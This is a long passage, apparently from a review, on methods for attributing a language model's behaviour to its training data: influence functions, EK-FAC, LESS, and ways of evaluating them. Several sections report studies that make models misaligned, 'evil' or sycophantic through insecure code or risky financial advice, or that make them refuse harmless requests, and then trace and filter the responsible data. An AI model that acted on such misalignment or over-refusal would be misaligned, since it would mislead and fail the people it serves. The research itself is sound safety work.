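The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Koh and Liang's method avoids writing out the Hessian but is still slow for models this large. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately from two small tables, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million.

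Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use EK-FAC this way, on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They couldn't check the estimates by retraining models of that size, so they used a substitute measure of how the finished model would shift if an example's weight changed slightly and the model had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. Agreement with this measure shows that EK-FAC approximates the influence formula well, but not that the formula predicts what retraining would do. The four models had not yet been trained for chat, so the study is about where a model's repertoire comes from, not why a finished assistant prefers one reply over another.

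The formula also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. In some directions the curvature is zero or negative, and dividing by it gives a meaningless result. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to capture.

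Even exact leave-one-out retraining handles near-duplicates poorly. Suppose fifty web pages in the training data state the same fact. Removing any one changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, although removing all fifty would remove the fact. Pruthi and colleagues prefer TracIn for this reason, as it credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

An example's influence also depends on when it appears in training. Later steps partly overwrite earlier ones, so a passage seen in the last hundred steps can count for more than the same passage seen at the start. Influence functions do not account for this order. The optimizer also matters, and the formulas above for TracIn and unrolling assume plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, adjusts for Adam by replacing the raw gradients of the training examples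 with the steps that Adam would take.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid most of this machinery by reversing the question. They ask how training on the model's output would change its loss on each training example. They take a text x that the model has written and make two copies of the model. One copy trains on x for ten steps, giving parameters θ₋, and the other trains for ten steps to make x less likely, giving θ₊. A correction keeps both copies from changing parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. Each training example zᵢ then gets the score

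|L(zᵢ, θ₋) − L(zᵢ, θ₊)|

This method requires no gradients for individual scores, but it requires running both copies over the entire training set for every text to be explained. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether an example made the text more or less likely.

### How researchers score the estimates

Park and colleagues proposed what has become the standard test, the *linear datamodelling score*. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data and adds up the estimated influence of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained five models on each.

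This test checks the order of the predictions, not their size. The influence scores for 1, 2, 3 and 10 rank all six subsets of two correctly, so they would get a perfect 1 even though they understate every effect by a quarter.

The test also provides little information about any one model, because it averages over many retrained ones, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They also found that scores calculated from untrained networks still predicted the effects of training data to some extent. Such scores can only reflect how similarly a network of that design processes the examples, so a respectable result on this test is weak evidence about what a given fine-tune learned.

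Another kind of test checks whether an attribution method can find sources known in advance. For instance, a researcher asks the model for a fact and checks whether the passages that state it rank near the top. But a passage can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which BM25, a search formula that matches words without using the model, beat attribution methods at this task.

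The most direct test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, because this matches the definition of influence. Berdoz and colleagues did this for four texts generated by a small model they had trained on books from Project Gutenberg. When they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that their method ranked highest, the retrained models assigned the texts lower probabilities than when three other methods chose the passages to remove. Four texts is a small sample.

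Most comparisons used a test that needs less computation. It takes one training step on the top-ranked passages and measures how much the probability of the text changes. With 20 passages, the average change was 471% for the paper's method, 258% for a search by similarity of meaning, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar, a gradient-based method. Random passages produced a change of 43%, so the small model was easy to change. The test may also favour the paper's method, which itself works by taking a few training steps.

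Estimates of a training example's influence can depend on the method used. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based methods agreed moderately well with one another but poorly with methods based on the model's internal states, on text embeddings or on shared words.

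### Ranking examples does not identify features

Even a perfectly accurate influence score would not identify what a model learned from a training example. In one of Berdoz and colleagues' tests, their model, trained on books, continued a sentence from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe, with a muddled first-person account of a battle. The top-ranked training passage came from the same novel and was also a first-person account of a battle. The model could have learned Roe's style, first-person narration, or the vocabulary of war from this passage, and the score doesn't measure how much each contributed.

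Berdoz and colleagues also highlighted the words in the passage whose probability changed most, among them "I", "flag" and "bullets". This narrows down the possible explanations, but they say they haven't shown that those words played any causal role. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, note more generally that a document's source, its structure and the words it shares with the query can each produce the same score.

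The problem is worse for a translated author, because every training text has both the author's and the translator's features. In the two-feature model from the first section, these had values of 1 and 3 in every text, so all the texts have the same gradient and the same influence on any output. Identical scores can't show whether the model relies on the author or the translator. Real passages differ, so they would get different scores, but those at the top and bottom of the ranking would all still be Dostoevsky in Garnett's English.

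Changing the output being studied can work better than ranking more examples. Sindlinger and colleagues take an example's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtract its influence on an almost identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The influence on whatever the two sentences share mostly cancels. Comparing "till" with "until" in the same sentence would likewise single out the passages from which the model learned Garnett's habit. This finds only the sources of the habit, while the check on the two probabilities described earlier shows whether the model has it.

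*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". The formula is the same as for influence functions, except that f is the strength of the activation in that direction. This helps when the concept is broader than any single answer. If the researcher had found the "Dostoevsky" direction using Garnett's translations, the method wouldn't separate the author from the translator, because the direction could represent Garnett just as well.

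Koh and Liang's method can also estimate the effect of editing an example, which comes closer to testing a feature. If z̃ is the edited version of z, then

change in θ when z̃ replaces z ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ (∇L(z, θ) − ∇L(z̃, θ))

Suppose a 6 replaces the 10 in the four-number example. The two gradients are −12 and −4, so the predicted change is (1/4) × (1/2) × (−8) = −1. The true average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, so the prediction is exactly right. (The number of examples stays the same, which removes the earlier error.)

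For Dostoevsky, existing translations provide suitable edits. If z is a passage in Garnett's English and z̃ is the same passage in Pevear and Volokhonsky's, the subtraction removes most of what the two versions have in common, including the scene. Adding up the differences over a whole novel would estimate how changing the translator affects the model. That is a large change, so the straight-line estimate could be far off. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when people act on them. Fine-tuning once on the other translation would measure the effect directly, so the estimate is most useful for choosing among many possible edits before a training run.

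Scoring the influence of individual tokens rather than whole documents has worked at least once. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and others to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had combined the influence of common function words, odd tokens in harmless text and toxic passages. When the researchers scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic output and penalised the worst 2% during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

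The remaining option is to mix the training data so that author and translator vary independently. Someone could fine-tune a single model on equal amounts of the four author-translator combinations from the crossed design described earlier, then calculate each passage's influence on a new page of Garnett's Dostoevsky. Suppose the average scores, in invented units, are 5 for Pevear and Volokhonsky's Dostoevsky, which shares only the author with the new page; 3 for Garnett's Tolstoy, which shares only the translator; and 1 for Pevear and Volokhonsky's Tolstoy, which shares neither. Having the same author then adds 4 to the score, and having the same translator adds 2.

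These averages have the same weaknesses as the scores they are computed from, and the scores of a group's members don't reliably add up to the effect of the group, as in the example of the 3 and the 10. With only four groups, a researcher can measure the group effects directly by training a model on each of the fifteen combinations that include at least one group. The groups should be the same size, because leaving out whole datasets makes large ones look more influential than they are (Isonuma and Titov, 2024, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*). A model trained only on Garnett's Dostoevsky would still need its own test, because crossing the training data changes what a model learns.

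## What influence scores pick up, and whether changing the data confirms them

A crossed design can also test the influence scores. Many of the methods that need less compute score a training example by how closely its gradient matches that of a test example. A close match could mean that the two examples draw on the same knowledge or skill, as researchers often assume, or that their answers have the same form. These explanations are hard to separate in most datasets, because the kind of question and the form of the answer go together. Tests of factual knowledge are usually multiple choice, for example, so two questions could match because of the facts or because both call for a letter.

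### Five benchmarks in seven formats

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the task and the answer format independently. They took questions from five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting what a program will output). They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which made 35 datasets. The formats belong to three classes:

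- judging a proposed answer (True/False or Yes/No)
- choosing one of four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4)
- writing the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data

For each of 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers, so that shared answer words couldn't make two gradients similar. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the gradient of every example in one dataset and that of every example in another.

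Single gradients are noisy, and noisier in some datasets than in others, which lowers these averages by different amounts. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

Here c(A, B) is the average cosine between examples from datasets A and B, and c(A, A) is the average cosine between different examples within A. If c(A, B) is 0.08, c(A, A) is 0.25 and c(B, B) is 0.16, the corrected cosine is 0.08 / √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

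The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same answer format, and about 0 between datasets with the same task but formats from different classes, much like datasets that shared neither. Mathematics questions answered with a letter were therefore more similar by this measure to trivia questions answered with a letter than to mathematics questions answered "True".

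The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held in early checkpoints from the original training of OLMo and Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's post-training.

These averages are weak evidence about single facts. When Kim and colleagues compared two formats of the same benchmark, at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs contained the same question twice. Even if those pairs had a cosine of 0.5, they would raise the uncorrected average by less than 0.01. So gradient similarity might still link a question to a passage that states its answer.

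Some of what the study calls format may also be a skill, because checking a proposed answer is a different task from choosing among four. That would explain part of the gap between classes, but not why mathematics and trivia look so similar within the same class. The study covers only question answering in English, and one of its classes contains only JSON.

### What LESS selected

The result bears directly on the data-selection method LESS. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start with a large pool of examples and a few examples of a target task. Their method has four steps:

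1. They fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At every checkpoint, they compute the gradient for the target examples and the step that the Adam optimizer would take on each candidate.
3. They score each candidate by how well its steps line up with the target's gradients.
4. They train a model on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

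The score for candidate z and target example z′ is

score(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z′, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

where Γ is Adam's step, θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because longer answers tend to have smaller average gradients. A plain dot product, as in TracIn, favoured short answers so heavily that the selected data worked worse.

"LESS: Selecting Influential Data for Targeted Instruction Tuning" claims that its method, LESS, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that uses the reasoning the target needs. In the paper's main example, the target is a question in Bengali about a passage. Two simpler methods picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. This shows that LESS wasn't just matching the language. But the English example probably shares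 both a skill and an answer format with the target, so it can't show which one LESS matched.

Kim and colleagues grouped LESS's selected examples by answer format. The table combines their results with the test scores that Xia and colleagues report for LLaMA-2-7B. The last column shows the share of selected examples in the target's own format, divided by that format's share of the pool.

| Target test | Form of its answers | Score, random 5% | Score, LESS 5% | Score, whole pool | Over-representation of that form |
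|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | A letter | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 times |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | Reasoning, then an answer | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA (questions about passages, in nine languages) | A few words | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 1.9 times |

Letter answers make up 0.9% of the pool, so although they are 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, they are still only about 3% of it. The larger shift was away from long answers, which make up 68% of the pool but about 14% of the selection, a ratio of 0.2. So LESS mostly shifted the selection toward brief answers, for a test with brief answers. The ratio for BBH depends on the sorting program, which missed many examples of written-out reasoning. Counting everything from the pool's reasoning dataset as reasoning lowers that ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.

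This reanalysis doesn't separate format from task, because they occur together in the pool. Examples with letter answers often test knowledge, so LESS might have selected them for the knowledge. The main evidence against the "reasoning skills" interpretation is the crossed experiment, and the reanalysis shows that LESS's selections are consistent with that experiment's results.

Format matching can also be useful. A model that has practised answering with a letter may score higher on MMLU, just as Tülu 3 scored lower when a page layout prompted one-word answers. Kim and colleagues accept LESS's gains and dispute only the explanation. They suggest converting the whole pool to one answer format before selecting from it. If LESS still beat random selection by as much, format could not be the main reason. Until someone runs that test, a developer who uses LESS to build a "reasoning model" may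 end up with one that has mainly practised the expected form of answer.

### More abstract links in pretraining data

Two studies of models' original training seem to contradict this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that the most influential documents were more abstractly related to the output in larger models, and that some influence carried over between languages. Surprisingly, it also found that influence fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the opposite order. For instance, a page that says "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie" might hardly affect how a model completes "Marie Curie was born in".

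*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million documents from the original training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, by their influence on the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The mathematics questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, or the solution to a linear equation.

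For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematics questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it existed elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not retrieving answers.

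Worked solutions to slope questions also have similar layouts and phrasing, which could explain some of the overlap between them. This similarity doesn't explain as well why computer code ranked so high for solutions written in ordinary English.

Both sets of findings may hold, because the studies compared different things. Kim and colleagues compared short answers with other short answers. When an answer is a single letter, its gradient mostly trains the model to reply with a letter. Ruis and colleagues compared web pages and code with full worked solutions, which are longer and include the steps of the method. Few of those web pages and code files probably looked like a chatbot's answer, so a shared answer format was less likely to dominate the influence scores.

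The formulas differ too. Kim and colleagues compared gradients directly, while the two pretraining studies used influence functions with EK-FAC, whose inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions where the training loss curves steeply. A format common in the data may well create such directions, in which case this correction would reduce its weight. Ruis and colleagues have some evidence that the correction helps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. They did not retrain the two Cohere models from scratch, which would have cost far too much.

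### Facts that exist only in the training data

To measure how often a ranking is right, researchers need to know which documents taught a model a fact, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a fixed value, and about made-up rules, such as one that sends stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. They then asked about each fact in wording that none of its training documents had used, and checked whether the attribution methods ranked those documents first.

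The experiments changed one property of the training data at a time, starting with the number of differently worded documents for each fact. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had only one, but when each had 50, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 35% throughout. On the made-up rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%.

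They also added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about an irrelevant function. The distractors reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing and also lowered EK-FAC's. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, since a document could rank highly for resembling the question without containing the answer. BM25, the word-matching search formula, did well in every setting, but it had an unusual advantage because each function had a unique name.

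Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two features of the usual calculation. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with probability 0.3 keeps 70% of its weight, but one predicted with probability 0.99 keeps only 1%. So the better a model has learned a fact, the less the tokens that state it contribute to the score.

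The researchers tested a remedy for each problem, separately and together. The table shows what share of the right documents a simple gradient comparison found, with 50 documents per function and distractors present.

| Loss used for the gradients | Average over all tokens | Average over the 10 highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

For one of the made-up rules, changing the loss raised the rank of a document that taught the rule from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. Under the usual loss, the highest-scoring tokens were the names of items rather than the words that gave the outcome.

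Yu and colleagues then tested the rankings on FTRACE-TREX, an older fact-tracing benchmark, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. If a ranking is good, removing more of its top documents should make the model forget more. At the largest removal, changing the loss increased TRAK's drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. Changing the loss and restricting the score to the top 10 tokens increased EK-FAC's drop from 30% to 46%. These are averages over eight retraining runs. Most of the improvement came from the loss, since the token restriction changed the results by at most six points.

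The invented facts all had one-token answers, and each model learned only one kind of task. A model's politeness or politics isn't confined to a few tokens, so the second remedy may not work for traits like these. Choosing how many tokens to count also requires knowing some of the right answers in advance.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Kowal and colleagues tested how removing training examples affects a behaviour instead of a fact. They used their method, Concept Influence, which traces a concept's direction in the activations back to training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to evil or to sycophancy, removed different shares of them, retrained, and had a judge model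 score the retrained models' answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the scores substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-ranked 10 to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's score was about 1 after training on all the data and roughly ten times higher after training on only the highest-ranked examples.

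One example suggests why a direction can work better than a single output. The fine-tuned Qwen answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by theme, ordinary influence functions ranked themes such as legal terms and tax relief highest, while Concept Influence, which uses a direction, ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

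A much faster method measures how strongly each example activates the direction, without computing gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It often did as well as Concept Influence when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

The low-compute method also worked best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come simply from using less data, since harmful answers became more common as the amount of training data grew.

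In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary chatbot habits. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from its makers' post-training data and studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, probes, comparisons of activations and a judge model that read each document. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

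For nearly every behaviour except refusal, removing the training examples that influence scores ranked most responsible reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but the model used such phrases just as often after the researchers removed the 10% of examples ranked most responsible. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold type didn't fall.

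They had checked their methods on a model whose misalignment had a known source. Its training data mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and the advice made the model broadly misaligned. Each method below removed 6,000 of the 12,000 documents.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky finance documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
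| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0.0% |

Comparing activations left more of the bad documents in the data than EK-FAC did, but half as much misalignment. Unless that difference is due to chance, some of the finance documents contributed more to the misalignment than others, so the number of bad documents a method catches doesn't fully measure how well it works.

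So the methods could find a distinct source when there was one. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the chatbot habits had no such source in the fine-tuning data, because OLMo had already learned them as part of an assistant character. Its earlier training included the Tülu 3 data. Fine-tuning only on coding problems also brought out the liberal lean and the two-sided answers, as expected if OLMo had already learned them, but it did not bring out refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier version of OLMo that had not seen the Tülu 3 data.

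If they are right, the fine-tuning data made the model act as an assistant, and the habits came with that role rather than being taught by the data. But their fine-tuning was a scaled-down version of the real process, and they tested each behaviour with only 100 questions.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

An influence score predicts how a model would change if a training example's weight changed, so deleting examples or giving them more weight should test it directly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to the approximations, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the loose connection between changes in a model's parameters and its behaviour.

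*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these changes in weight with changes in content. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the same 64,000 examples from a version of the Tülu 3 data. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Using EK-FAC, they picked the 1,600 examples that should strengthen abstention most and the 1,600 that should weaken it most. They then retrained each model after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight, or keeping its questions and replacing the answers.

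Deleting or doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did no better than the same changes to random examples. Other weights didn't help. Replacing the answers had a much larger effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced 1,600 answers with refusals such as "I am unable to provide a useful response".

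| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Strengthening" examples rewritten | "Weakening" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the answers to encourage compliance had the opposite effect. The gains were largest on the two kinds of unanswerable question used to compute the scores, so the models did not simply refuse everything more often. But they became somewhat less accurate about when to abstain. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

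These results show that the ranking found examples well suited to teaching abstention once their answers were replaced with refusals, but not that the original examples had taught the models to abstain. Many examples at both ends of the ranking were about things nobody could know, and refusals attached to such questions would teach abstention better than refusals attached to random ones. The new refusals worked in both the "strengthening" and "weakening" examples, although the scores had predicted opposite effects for the original answers. According to the paper itself, rewriting doesn't test what an influence score predicts.

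A ranking computed for the smallest model also generally worked for the other three. This could save money, and it suggests that the ranking partly reflects the examples themselves, not just what one model learned from them.

The researchers repeated the comparison for refusing harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. On the HarmBench safety test, the original model scored 0.841. It scored 0.825 after they deleted the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal, and the same after they deleted those that supposedly weakened it. Replacing the answers in the first set with compliant ones cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they did the same to random examples. When they taught the model to refuse more, it also refused more harmless requests.

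Deleting the 1,600 examples may have done so little because they were only 2.5% of the data, and others among the remaining 62,400 probably taught much the same thing. Rewriting examples can have an effect even when many others teach the original lesson, because it adds a new one.

### What a ranking can support

On its own, an influence ranking only identifies examples worth investigating. It doesn't show which skill the model learned, because the top examples may share only an answer format with the test. A low rank doesn't rule out an example either, as the document ranked 1,499th shows.

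Retraining without the top-ranked examples can support a causal claim if the researcher also retrains without an equal number of random examples and repeats both runs. If the behaviour falls more after removing the top-ranked examples than after removing the random ones, the top-ranked examples as a group helped cause it in that model and that mixture of data. If it doesn't, the ranking may be wrong, other examples may teach the same thing, or the model may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning. Adding the top-ranked examples to unrelated training data can help distinguish these cases. When Rosser and Lee took the examples ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems, the model began to refuse again.

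Even a successful removal takes out all of a passage's features together. Testing a single feature requires changing it and leaving the rest of the passage alone. For a model trained on Garnett's Dostoevsky, a researcher could change only "till" to "until" in the passages ranked highest for "till", then retrain. A second run would make the same number of changes in randomly chosen passages that contain "till". If the model's preference for "till" fell in both runs but fell further in the first, the ranking would have identified the passages that contributed most to that preference. If it fell equally in both, the word would still be the cause, but a simple word search would have been as useful as the ranking.
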